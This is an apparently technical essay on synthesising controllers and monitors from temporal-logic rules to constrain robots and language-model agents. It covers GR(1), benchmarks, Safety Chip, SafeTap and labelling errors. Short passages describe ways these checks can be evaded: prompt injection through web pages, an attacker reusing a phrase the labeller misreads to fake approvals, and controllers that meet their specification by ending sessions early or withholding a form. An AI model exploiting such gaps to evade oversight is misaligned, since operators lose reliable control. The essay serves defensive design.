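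Agent sessions end, so synthesis from LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, matters more here. It is also 2EXPTIME-complete, but it is easier in practice. LTLf automata only have to recognise finite traces, which makes them simpler to determinise, and solving the game takes polynomial time in the size of the automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the doubly exponential blow-up is rare in practice and that LTLf solvers scale significantly better than LTL solvers. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesiser that solves the game while it is still constructing the automaton, and that outperformed existing tools on the paper's benchmarks.

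### A cheaper kind of specification

Engineers can avoid the double exponential by writing specifications in a restricted form. The best known is GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", which Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, developed for hardware and which robotics researchers soon took up. Its central formula has the shape

`(G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pm) → (G F q1 ∧ … ∧ G F qn)`

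Each p and q is a Boolean combination of propositions without temporal operators. If the environment makes every p true infinitely often, the system must make every q true infinitely often. The engineer can also add conditions on the first step and rules that relate each step to the next.

Many other rules fit the required form after a small change. For example, the assumption that approval eventually follows every referral, `G(referred → F approved)`, is not in that form, but the engineer can add a bit called `waiting`, which is true from a referral until the next approval, and write `G F ¬waiting` instead. Expressing the past operator "once" also takes one extra bit.

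Some rules cannot be written in GR(1) because it allows only one implication for the whole specification. For example, it cannot express "if the supervisor keeps answering, refunds keep going out, and if the courier keeps calling, parcels keep going out". It can only require that refunds and parcels both keep going out if the supervisor keeps answering and the courier keeps calling.

In return, the amount of computation is polynomial in the number of states. Bloem and colleagues prove a bound on the number of symbolic steps proportional to m·n·N², where m and n are the numbers of recurring conditions on the two sides and N is the number of states. Each symbolic step processes a whole set of states at once.

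However, N is the number of ways to assign true or false to all the propositions, so it doubles with every proposition added. Twenty propositions give 1,048,576 states, and forty give about 1.1 trillion. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a lift in a ten-storey building needs twenty propositions, ten for the call buttons and ten for the lift's position. Only 10,240 of the resulting states are legal, because the lift can be on only one floor at a time. Tools can exploit such structure, so the raw number of states is a poor predictor of running time.

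Their larger case study shows that synthesis can still become slow as the problem grows. They synthesised an arbiter for a widely used hardware bus. The arbiter decides which of several components, called masters, may send data next. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times larger than one written by hand, whereas the size of the handwritten circuit hardly depended on the number of masters. Deciding whether the specification was realizable took only a small fraction of the time, and constructing the strategy took most of the rest. Performance also depended heavily on how they wrote the specification. Adding one auxiliary variable made larger problems feasible, even though an extra variable doubles the nominal number of states.

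### Why monitors escape most of this

Once a tool has built the automaton, a monitor only looks up one next state for each event and doesn't have to solve a game. The automaton can be enormous in principle, but the one for the refund shop's approval rule has only three states.

Monitors are also easier to run when there are many rules. Forty rules of three states each can run as forty separate monitors, with 120 states in total and forty lookups per event. If any monitor detects a violation, the agent has broken a rule. A synthesised controller has to satisfy all the rules at once, so the tool must in general combine the automata into one with up to 3^40 states, or about 12 billion billion, although many of them may be unreachable. But separate monitors miss conflicts between rules, such as when one rule requires the agent to send an email after a refund and another forbids it.

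Forty lookups take far less time than one call to a language model, so computational complexity cannot explain why so few deployed agents run under temporal monitors.

### How much the tools can solve

The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP) gives a better idea than worst-case results of how often the worst case arises. Its 2025 collection for LTL contained 1,586 specifications, and each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per problem. The winner, *ltlsynt*, solved 1,297 (82%), and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295.

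The problems vary widely in difficulty. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) reran four tools on 1,585 of these specifications with a 30-minute limit. All four tools solved 924 of the problems in under ten seconds each, and 128 went unsolved, so only a few hundred problems distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one.

The new version of SemML decided whether the specification was realizable in 1,412 cases, and completed 1,391 when it also had to produce a Mealy machine. It avoids building the full automaton. Each state is labeled with what remains to be satisfied, and a small machine-learning model uses these labels to suggest which states to explore next. The tool checks from time to time whether the part it has built is enough to decide the game. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver does not rely on the suggestion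 being right.

These specifications are not agent policies, so the percentages do not apply directly to agents. But a policy like the refund shop's, with four propositions and three rules, is tiny by comparison. Holzer and colleagues, who used the competition's specifications to build their benchmark, report that generating a sample, including its controller, takes seconds on a single processor core.

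### Letting a language model write the controller

In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues replaced the synthesis algorithm with a language model and kept a formal check. They removed all names and comments from the 1,586 specifications so that the model could not recognise a familiar problem by its title.

1. The model reads the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design. If it thinks the specification is unrealizable, it writes a circuit for the environment instead, which has to defeat every possible system.
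2. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of the circuit, tests it against the original specification.
3. If some run violates the specification, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. The model receives it with an instruction to repair the circuit, and the new version goes back to the checker.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt, 1,449 after one round of repair and 1,467 after two. The final figure is 92% of the collection and 170 more than the winner of the 2025 competition solved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from the counterexamples, rising from 1,193 to 1,355. The comparison with the competition winner somewhat overstates the language models' advantage, since SemML 2.0 had already narrowed the gap. SemML 2.0 decided 1,412 problems and produced machines for 1,391, so GPT-5.5 leads it by 55 and 76 problems respectively, though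 time limits and hardware differed.

This is consistent with the 2EXPTIME result, which concerns methods that must answer correctly on every input. The loop is allowed to fail, as it did on 119 problems. Checking a circuit is also much easier than finding one. A circuit that the checker approves has the same guarantee as one that is correct by construction. Some of the 119 failures may also be correct circuits, because the checker ran out of time on a significant fraction of them.

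Writing in Verilog helps GPT-5.5 and Gemini. One specification describes a device that watches 27 clients and raises a signal once every client has reported since the last signal. A table with one state for each set of clients that have reported would need about 134 million states. In Verilog, a 27-bit register can store the same information, and the program takes fewer than twenty lines. On the 57 hardest specifications with an adjustable size, SemML and *ltlsynt* each solved 19, while GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average.

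Most of GPT-5.5's ability to solve these problems comes from reasoning before answering. It solved 123 problems with reasoning switched off, 911 at the lowest reasoning setting, 1,287 at the medium one and 1,392 at the highest. The highest setting used about 6,900 reasoning tokens per problem on average, and one hard problem took about four minutes. That is too long for a customer to wait for a reply, but a shop would synthesise its controller once, in advance.

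Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, had reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested the same competition's problems but kept only the 433 marked as realizable. *ltlsynt* solved 396 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 229. *ltlsynt* was also much faster, averaging 4.6 seconds on the problems it solved against 107 for GPT-5. (*Natural Synthesis* lists the GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, which makes it look far worse than it was.)

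The set-ups differed in almost every respect. Egolf and colleagues wanted to know what a language model can do on its own, so they asked GPT-5 once per problem, at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens and no counterexamples. GPT-5 solved 229 problems when it answered in the model checker's input language, but only 150 when it used a compact format for circuits built from single logic gates, which is harder to write.

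Of the 204 problems that GPT-5 did not solve in the better format, it ran out of tokens on 72 and made syntax errors on 51, and the checker timed out on 41. Only 40 answers were well-formed designs that the checker proved wrong.

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to their use of Verilog, counterexamples, larger reasoning budgets and unrealizable specifications. Counterexamples cannot be the main reason, because GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems without any. The reasoning budget does not explain the whole difference either, because GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved 81% of the full collection on the first attempt, compared with 53% for GPT-5 on the realizable problems. The other possible causes are the newer model, the output language, the token limit and the choice of problems, and neither study separates their effects. The later result is the relevant one for an engineer who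 wants a controller today, because the engineer can use a strong model, a convenient language and a checker together.

### Tool calls carry unbounded data

All these results concern propositions that are true or false, but a tool call contains amounts, order numbers, addresses and free text, which can take an unlimited number of values. Monitoring these values is easy because a monitor only compares the ones that occur, whereas a synthesis tool has to produce a strategy that works for every possible value.

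Researchers have extended the logic in two main ways. LTL modulo theories allows comparisons such as `amount ≤ limit` in place of propositions, over numbers that an arithmetic solver can handle. Temporal stream logic separates control from data. A formula specifies when the system applies a function to a value, but not what the function computes.

Synthesis is undecidable once a specification can store and update unbounded numbers, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every specification. Two counters are enough if rules can increase them, decrease them and compare them with zero. A specification with two such counters can describe the run of any computer program, so an algorithm that handled every such specification could also determine whether any program halts, which is impossible.

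In one example, an agent owes a customer some number of dollars, may pay one dollar per step, and must eventually settle the debt. A common approach replaces the comparison "paid at least as much as owed" with a proposition, `settled`, and passes the problem to an ordinary LTL tool. The tool doesn't model the arithmetic, so it wrongly reports that the environment can win by keeping `settled` false forever.

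A second program detects that this is impossible and adds a fact, for example that paying when one dollar is left settles the debt. The LTL tool then finds a new "winning" strategy in which two dollars are always left. Each such fact rules out only one more amount, and the debt can be any size, so the loop never finishes. The missing fact is that the debt is eventually settled if the agent keeps paying. The method in *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (2025) adds long-run facts like this one as well as facts about single steps. *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, by Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, extends GR(1) to integers and real numbers using an arithmetic solver. Neither method can succeed on every specification.

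How much this matters for agents depends on the rule. A refund cap of $42 needs one comparison and therefore one proposition. For approvals of individual orders, the shop can run one copy of a small controller per order, as long as no rule depends on several orders at once. A $500 limit on the day's refunds does, but a counter in whole cents has only 50,001 values and fits in 16 bits. Adding it multiplies the number of states by up to 65,536, so synthesis takes much more computation but remains decidable. Most business rules have a natural bound like this. The content of an email does not, and no list of comparisons captures whether the text is honest or polite.

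### What the guarantee assumes

A synthesised controller meets its guarantees in every environment that the specification permits, so somebody has to write down what the environment may do. Hardware engineers can often look this up. For the bus arbiter, Bloem and colleagues could take assumptions from the published standard, which forbids a device from blocking the bus forever. But the standard left many points open, and writing a complete specification was not trivial. No such standard exists for customers, web pages or most software tools. The description of a refund tool lists its arguments, but usually not whether the tool may hang, fail halfway or report success twice.

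An engineer could permit everything, but then few useful promises survive. Suppose the shop wants two rules:

- Every request is eventually resolved: `G(request → F resolved)`
- Nothing is resolved before the customer is identified: `G(resolved → O identified)`

The customer controls `request` and `identified`, and the agent controls `resolved`. If a customer asks once and never identifies themselves, the agent must break either the second rule by resolving the request or the first by leaving it open. The two rules together are therefore unrealizable, like the shop's rules on refunds and approvals, although many ordinary sessions satisfy both.

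That answer is useful because it reveals a gap in the policy before any customer finds it. SemML 2.0 can also output the environment's winning strategy, which here is to ask and then stay anonymous. Bloem and colleagues doubted they would have reached a complete and consistent specification of the arbiter without the synthesis algorithm.

If the shop assumes that the customer eventually identifies themselves (`F identified`) and requires the two rules only under that assumption, the specification becomes realizable. A three-state controller that sees the customer's current input before it acts is enough.

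| State | Customer's input | Agent's output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, nothing open | no request, no identification | nothing | same |
| Anonymous, nothing open | request only | nothing | anonymous, request open |
| Anonymous, nothing open | identification only | nothing | identified |
| Anonymous, nothing open | request and identification | resolve | identified |
| Anonymous, request open | no identification | nothing | same |
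| Anonymous, request open | identification | resolve | identified |
| Identified | request | resolve | same |
| Identified | no request | nothing | same |

If the customer never identifies themselves, the assumption is false and the formula is satisfied whatever the agent does, so it formally guarantees nothing. In this example the agent still behaves well, because the assumption has no deadline. The customer might identify themselves at any later step, and an agent that had already resolved the request would then have broken the rule. Every winning controller must therefore wait until the customer is identified. The shop is still protected against anonymous requests, although a customer who never identifies themselves is not guaranteed an answer.

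If the shop instead assumes that customers identify themselves within three steps, the assumption is definitely false at step four for anyone who has not. From then on, a controller can resolve anonymous requests without violating the specification. Bloem and colleagues describe this as a drawback of their own algorithm, whose controllers can behave arbitrarily once the environment has violated an assumption.

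The remedy is to keep the prohibition outside the assumption:

`G(resolved → O identified) ∧ (assumption → G(request → F resolved))`

The controller in the table also satisfies this formula. The formula now requires an answer only for customers who identify themselves in time, but the controller never resolves an anonymous request, whatever the customer does.

Finite sessions create another loophole, because an LTLf controller may stop as soon as the trace so far satisfies the formula. If the specification assumes that the customer eventually identifies themselves (`F identified`), that assumption is false on the trace until they do, and a false assumption satisfies the specification. The agent can therefore satisfy it by ending the session after the first message, before the customer has identified themselves. The assumption has to cover what the customer would have done if the agent had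 continued the session.

A controller can also satisfy its specification by making the assumption fail. Suppose the shop assumes that customers eventually identify themselves, but they can do so only through a form that the agent sends. If the agent never sends the form, nobody is identified, and the specification no longer requires the agent to answer anyone. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* addresses this problem by assuming that the environment satisfies its assumptions as long as the system does not prevent it. In simple cases, rewording the assumption is enough. The shop can instead assume `G(form → F identified)`, which means that a customer who receives the form eventually completes it. Withholding the form no longer makes this assumption false, so the agent has to send it to have any chance of resolving the request.

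With several assumptions, the engineer must also decide which promises depend on each one. In GR(1), if the supervisor never replies, the agent no longer has to serve even the customers who need no approval. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* shows that several measures of robustness lead to specifications with a separate implication for each group of assumptions and promises, so one failed assumption need not cancel every promise. GR(1) cannot express these specifications, so the engineer must solve a more general game.

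## What made these methods work for robots?

Robotics researchers made reactive synthesis work by describing a robot's world with a few true-or-false facts about which part of the map the robot was in, what its sensors detected and which of its devices were on. They also had motion controllers that could reliably carry out each step of the resulting plan. Even so, the methods did not come into wide use in robotics. More recent systems, in which a language model directs the robot, use temporal logic only to restrict what the model does. Some agents that call software tools work under conditions similar to those of the early robots, but agents with open-ended access to the web or a computer do not.

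### From a map to a controller

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) described how to get from a floor plan and a list of rules to a moving robot. The robot can react at any time, whereas in their earlier version, *Where's Waldo?* (2007), it checked its sensors only when it entered a new part of the map.

The engineer first divides the map into regions, each a convex polygon. Each region has a proposition, such as `r5`, which is true when the robot is in region 5, so exactly one region proposition is true at any moment. A device like a camera has a proposition that is true while the device is on. The robot controls the region and device propositions. The environment controls the rest, which come from binary sensors, such as one that detects whether a person is in view. The engineer models how a sensor's reading may change, but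 not why it changes.

A synthesis tool computes an automaton from a GR(1) specification that combines these assumptions with the rules for the robot. Each state of the automaton specifies a region and the devices that should be on, and the sensor readings determine the next state.

A move in the automaton, such as "go from region 1 to region 9", still has to be turned into commands for the wheels. For each move between adjacent regions, the robot has a motion controller that works from any starting point in the first region and enters no third region on the way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used a method that maps the first region, a polygon, onto a disk and solves Laplace's equation there. The solution is like a landscape that slopes down towards the exit, with no hollows where the robot could get stuck. If a controller failed from some corner of region 1, the robot could violate its specification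 even though the automaton was correct.

### Searching for Nemo

Their main example is a search on a map with 12 regions. The robot looks for Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds him, it stays there and turns on its camera. If he disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search.

The environment controls one proposition, `nemo`, and the robot controls 13, for the 12 regions and the camera. The engineer assumes that Nemo is out of view at the start and that `nemo` can change only while the robot is in one of the four search regions. The requirements include the following:

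| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| From region 1 the robot can only stay or move to region 9 | `G(r1 → (X r1 ∨ X r9))` |
| When Nemo is in view, the camera is on | `G(X nemo → X camera)` |
| When he is not, the camera is off | `G(¬X nemo → ¬X camera)` |
| The robot keeps returning to region 5 unless Nemo is in view | `G F (r5 ∨ nemo)` |

"Next" appears on both sides of the camera rules because the robot senses first and then acts. Another rule makes the robot stay in its region while Nemo is in view. The other search regions have goals like the one for region 5. Software can generate the movement rules from the map, so the engineer only has to write the rules specific to the mission.

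Fourteen true-or-false propositions have 16,384 possible combinations, but the rules allow only 16. Either Nemo is out of view, the camera is off and the robot is in any of 12 regions, or Nemo is in view in one of four regions and the camera is on.

In the run that Kress-Gazit and colleagues show, the robot starts in region 3 and finds Nemo in region 5. It stays there with the camera on until he disappears, then continues through the search regions. If somebody picks up the robot and moves it elsewhere, the program stops with an error. If the sensor reports Nemo in region 9, which the assumptions exclude, the automaton has no next state.

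The formula is also slightly weaker than the English. If Nemo keeps appearing and disappearing in region 5 forever, `nemo` is true infinitely often, which satisfies all four search goals even if the robot never visits region 8.

In a larger example, a robot moves among 35 regions and herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points. One rule required the robot to start herding a dog on sight unless it was already herding a cat. Another required it to herd a cat unless it was already herding a mouse, and a third prohibited herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat had appeared at the same moment, the robot could not have followed all three rules. The synthesis tool produced no controller, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues added an exception for cats that appear with a dog. A programmer coding the behaviour by hand might have discovered the conflict only when the robot met both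 animals.

### What the field achieved and where it stalled

Later researchers relaxed the requirement for a complete map. In *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces* (Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas, 2013), the robot updates its model as it moves and revises its plan accordingly. *Iterative Temporal Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems in Partially Unknown Environments* (Maly, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2013) does something similar for robots with more complicated dynamics, without repeating the computation for the temporal formula whenever the robot meets an unexpected obstacle.

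*Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018) reviewed the first decade or so of this work. By then, engineers could use tools such as LTLMoP and TuLiP to turn a specification into a controller for a simulated or physical robot. Other software helped them find out why a specification was unrealizable and how to change it. Researchers had also moved beyond yes-or-no guarantees to specifications such as "deliver the package to office B or C with probability above 0.95".

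But the review describes the techniques as "not yet widely used". Teams of highly trained programmers still mostly built complex robot behaviour by hand and relied on extensive testing. According to the review, motion planners or learned controllers were a better choice for some common jobs, such as reaching a goal in a cluttered room, and the main benefit of synthesis was in complicated tasks with many constraints and reactions.

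One obstacle was the size of the abstraction. In 2009, an automaton with a few hundred states took seconds to compute, and one with 50,000 states took about an hour. Later tools avoided listing every state, but a model detailed enough to match what a humanoid robot's body could do was still too large for synthesis. Engineers could use a motion planner to look for each movement as the robot needed it, rather than preparing controllers in advance. This works better for complicated robots but weakens the guarantee, because the plan may contain a physically impossible step.

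Size was still a concern in 2025. Fishell, Rodríguez and Santolucito (2025), in *Research Vision*, consider a game in which two cops chase a robber on a ten-by-ten grid. Each of the three players can be in 100 places, which gives 1,000,000 combinations of positions. The paper calls this far beyond any current LTL synthesis engine, though it reports no timings.

Another weakness of the 2009 method is that it assumes the sensors are always right. If the detector mistakes an orange cushion in region 5 for Nemo, the robot stays and films the cushion. This satisfies the specification, because the formula refers to the sensor's reading and not to the fish. More generally, the guarantee applies to the model, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a robot with a correct controller can still fail if the model does not match reality.

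They also listed two practical obstacles. Most robot software was not written in a way that made it easy to extract a symbolic model, and engineers had to learn to write specifications instead of programs. None of this proves that industry avoided these methods, but the review gives no sign of broad adoption.

### When a language model directs the robot

A language model can plan a household errand without a formula describing it, so an engineer can use logic only to specify what the robot must not do. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built with a 2023 version of GPT-4. A person writes constraints in English, the model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. Software then compiles the formulas into an automaton and uses it to check each action the model proposes. If an action would break a constraint, the software removes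 it, and the model receives an explanation and tries again.

In one example, the robot has to go to the toilet. It must enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The model first proposes the bathroom, then the living room, and the Safety Chip rejects both. The model then proposes the bedroom and completes the route in the right order.

The Safety Chip is a gate rather than a shield because it allows any action that leaves some path to an accepting state. The agent can finish only when the automaton is in an accepting state, so the Safety Chip can also enforce a rule like "close the fridge if you have opened it".

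Yang and colleagues tested it on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with one to five constraints per task. In one set of experiments, the constraints concerned only the order of visiting four rooms. The other set also had constraints involving objects, like the one about the fridge.

| System | Rooms: task done | Rooms: safe | Objects: task done | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
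| Model without constraints | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The design nearly guaranteed the two 100% safety rates, because the formulas were correct, the simulator supplied the true state of every object, and the software blocked bad actions before they happened. The 98% task completion rate is more informative, because it means the constraints rarely left the model stuck. Without the expert's check, mistranslated rules allowed some violations and lowered the completion rate.

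Yang and colleagues also ran two tasks on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, with up to ten constraints. The Safety Chip again had a 100% safety rate and completed 98% of runs. With the constraints only in the prompt, the model also completed 98% of runs but was safe in 34%, and in none of those with more than five constraints. When the constraints contradicted the task, the Safety Chip stopped, while the prompted model tried to finish the task anyway. This trial assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures.

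These baselines are outdated. A current model would probably follow ten written constraints much more often than GPT-4 did, which would narrow the gap. The methods still need correct formulas and correct truth values.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which combines a separate language model with control synthesis from LTL safety rules. The paper tests RoboGuard against attacks on the robot's planner.

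### A shield for a walking robot

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) synthesised a shield for a simulated four-legged robot. A person or a planning model gives a command in English, such as "trot slowly and turn left", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates it into a string of 17 bits. Eight bits specify which feet touch the ground now and next, two select the gait, four set the speed, and the last three are for turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the environment: terrain, slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery level and whether something has just disturbed the robot.

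That makes 131,072 possible actions and about a million possible environments, or 137 billion combinations. The rules, however, distinguish only a few cases, such as a speed above or below 3. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore write them in an LTL that can compare numbers stored in bits. Their examples include:

- `G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)`
- `G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)`
- `G(battery < 2 → ¬jump)`
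- `G(disturbance → F (gait = walk))`

One assumption about the environment is that the slope changes by at most two units from one step to the next. The first three rules each concern a single step, so ordinary code could enforce them without memory. The fourth requires memory because the shield has to keep track of whether the robot still needs to return to walking.

They did not synthesise the whole controller, although they say it would be possible. Terrain, contact forces and perception errors do not fit into a small finite model, so a fully synthesised controller would be too cautious, based on a drastically simplified world, or too large to compute. Goals such as taking an efficient path are also awkward to write as temporal constraints. The shield leaves those goals to the language model and replaces an action only when necessary.

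The experiments used four simulated robots, each in 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when they followed a person's commands, or about once per scenario, and 560 times when a language model did the planning. With the shield, they broke no rules in either setting. In a third setting, the planning model also received explanations of the shield's corrections. Its unsafe proposals fell to 356, so the shield was still needed.

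The simulator always kept changes in slope within the two-unit limit, so the tests did not show what happens when the slope assumption fails. The violation count also does not separate rules that need memory from rules that a simple check could enforce.

The shield slowed the robots from an average of 10.95 units to 7.08 under odd commands like "Show us how nervous you are". It intervened at a rate of about 7%. If that rate is per step, the shield made roughly 11,000 corrections in an experiment where the unshielded robots committed 123 violations, and the paper does not explain the difference.

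Running the shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, which is plausible for a table lookup and a few bit operations. The paper also reports under 4 milliseconds for each translation by Claude, which is hard to believe because a call to a large language model normally takes far longer. It is therefore doubtful that the whole loop would fit into the robot's 20-millisecond control cycle.

Rodríguez and Sánchez do not report how long synthesis took. Related work gives some idea, though for different problems. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), synthesizing a shield for a map with eight waypoints took 0.52 seconds with one rule and 17 seconds with three. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), which Rodríguez and Sánchez co-wrote with Corsi and Mallik, preparing shields in advance took a few minutes. The robot in that paper sees only nearby obstacles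 and adapts its shield as it moves, which took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. If the new shield would leave the robot without a safe position, the robot keeps the old one until it can switch.

### How tool-using agents compare

Whether robots are harder to formalise than software agents depends on which tools the agents have. Robots may seem harder because they move through continuous space and their sensors make mistakes, while a tool call is already a discrete event with a name.

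| | Robots in these studies | Bank agent with a fixed set of tools | Agent with a browser and a command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | listed moves and device settings | a few calls, such as "add payee" or "transfer" | any command, program or message |
| Propositions | sensor readings | mostly entries in the bank's records | often the meaning of a text |
| Environment | a map and limits on change | known outcomes for each call, plus an unpredictable customer | websites, people and other programs |
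| Tasks | new goals over the same regions and devices | a few recurring kinds of request | different from one request to the next |

Engineers made the robots' actions finite by deciding that 12 regions were enough for the search and 16 speeds were enough for the walking robot. A bank can do the same by offering its agent a transfer function and comparing the amount with a limit. The payment system then fills the role of the motion controller, provided that it either completes a transfer or reliably reports a failure. A finite set of actions is much harder to define for a command line. An agent can delete a file with a standard command, a short Python script or a program it has just downloaded, so a list of forbidden commands does not cover every deletion.

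**Observable propositions.** The bank agent may be able to observe some propositions more easily than a robot can. Whether a customer has confirmed a new payee in the bank's app is recorded in a database, so a program can look it up without a camera or a classifier. Detecting a threat in an email is more like a robot detecting Nemo, except that the email's sender may be trying to fool the detector.

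These methods worked for robots partly because engineers had a model of the environment. A robot's map rules out most of what could happen next, since the robot cannot jump from region 1 to region 5. For a language model agent making a bank transfer, the model might contain three outcomes: accepted, rejected and still pending. A customer can write anything to the agent, but the specification may need only a few facts, such as whether the customer has confirmed the payee. A web page can also contain almost anything, including instructions planted by an attacker, so an engineer can guarantee little about whether the agent will finish its task.

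Synthesis can handle changing tasks, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues counted quick changes of task among the situations where it helps most. An engineer can switch a robot from searching to delivering mail by rewriting only the mission's rules, because the regions and motion controllers stay the same. A bank agent can likewise reuse `payee_confirmed` and `transfer` in many policies. But a general assistant may book a flight and then repair a database, and each job needs new propositions and new code to determine when they are true.

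Other agents resemble the bank's. A smart-home assistant controls a known list of locks, lights and heaters, and the TempoBench bot that handles changes to a program has only two inputs and two outputs. The methods developed for robots should transfer fairly well to such settings, but some of these agents are so simple that a fixed workflow would do. Synthesis is more useful to a bank whose agent may combine its tools in many orders but must obey rules from several departments.

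## How can free text be turned into true-or-false propositions?

Software can read some propositions directly from a tool call, so checking a rule like "no refund before a lookup" requires no interpretation of text. Other propositions, such as "the customer agreed" or "the advice was harmful", depend on what somebody meant. Software has to label these using a language model or text patterns, and the labels will sometimes be wrong. Temporal rules make such errors worse because a monitor carries its state forward, so one wrong label can affect later verdicts. Labelling is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for rules about conversations, rather than rules about tool calls.

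### What the labelling function has to do

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define a labelling function as a mapping

`L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P`

Here, I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, O is the set of its possible outputs, and P is the set of propositions. The function takes a non-empty history of input-output pairs and returns the propositions that are true at the latest step. It needs the history because a single message is often ambiguous. If a customer writes "yes, go ahead", only the agent's previous question shows whether they agreed to a refund or a replacement.

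The definition allows any labeling mechanism, including a few lines of code, a trained classifier, a human reviewer or a language model. The reliability of the labels depends mostly on the proposition.

| Proposition | Where the answer comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the agent calls the refund tool | the name of the call | another tool can also move money |
| the refund exceeds $42 | an argument of the call | the amount is in another currency |
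| the agent has already refunded this order | earlier calls, or a database | the record is incomplete |
| the customer agreed | the conversation | the "yes" answered a different question |
| the advice was harmful | the conversation and expert knowledge | experts disagree |

Redesigning the product can make some propositions easier to label. For instance, the customer could press a button to agree, though this adds a step and wouldn't help establish whether advice was harmless. A labeller also can't identify an approval that the log never recorded, and Kekatos and colleagues found approvals largely absent from the attack traces in current benchmarks.

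### How labelling errors spread

Suppose a language model reads every message in the refund shop and reports whether a supervisor has just approved a refund. In steps without an approval, it wrongly reports an approval 1% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false approval in 50 such steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. After a false approval, `once approved` stays true, so the monitor permits every later refund.

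The chance falls to about 10% in a shorter session of ten steps. To keep it below 1% over 50 steps, the labeller could make at most one such error in about 5,000 steps.

Missed labels have the opposite effect. If the supervisor approves the refund once and the labeller misses the approval, `once approved` stays false and a gate blocks a legitimate refund. With a 1% miss rate, this happens to 1% of approved refunds, however long the session is. If the supervisor repeats the approval, the labeller may detect it the second time.

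But missed labels add up when a rule requires many events. Suppose a procedure has ten mandatory checks and the labeller recognises each one 95% of the time. The chance that it recognises all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the monitor reports a violation in about 40% of the sessions where the agent did everything right.

| Rule | Effect of a false label | Effect of a missed label |
|---|---|---|
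| `G(refund → O approved)` | a false `approved` permits every later refund | a missed `approved` turns a permitted refund into a violation |
| `G(refund → F confirmed)` | a false `confirmed` cancels a confirmation that is still due | a missed `confirmed` can leave a violation at the end of the session |
| `G ¬threat` | a false `threat` is a permanent violation | a missed `threat` hides a real violation |

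Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes "I'll look into it" for an approval will probably do so whenever the phrase appears. If the average error rate stays at 1% but the errors cluster in a few sessions, fewer than 39% of sessions are affected. But an attacker who finds a phrase that the labeller misreads can use it in every session, so the average error rate on ordinary conversations is a poor guide to security.

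### Separating the labels from the logic

Alamdari and colleagues tested whether it is better to ask a language model for the verdict on a whole rule or only for the labels. Their system, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), takes the labels at each step and applies LTL progression, the rewriting method that ContrAgent also uses. Writing `prg(φ)` for what remains of a formula φ after the current step, the main rewriting rules are:

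- a proposition becomes "true" or "false", according to the labels
- `X φ` becomes `φ`
- `G φ` becomes `prg(φ) ∧ G φ`
- `F φ` becomes `prg(φ) ∨ F φ`
- `φ U ψ` becomes `prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))`

Take the rule that the agent issues no refund until the customer has agreed, `(¬refund) U agreed`. At a step where neither proposition is true, the last rewriting rule gives

`false ∨ (true ∧ ((¬refund) U agreed))`

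which simplifies to the original formula. If `agreed` is true at the next step, the result is `true ∨ …`, which is simply "true", and the monitor reports that the rule is satisfied. If `refund` is true instead, the result is `false ∨ (false ∧ …)`, or "false", and the monitor reports a violation. Once the formula has become "true" or "false", later labels cannot change it. A single false `agreed` is enough to end the monitoring of this rule.

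Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that once it reports a rule as violated or satisfied, no continuation of the session could change that result. The theorem assumes that the labelling function never assigns a wrong proposition or misses a relevant one, which is the assumption most likely to fail for free text.

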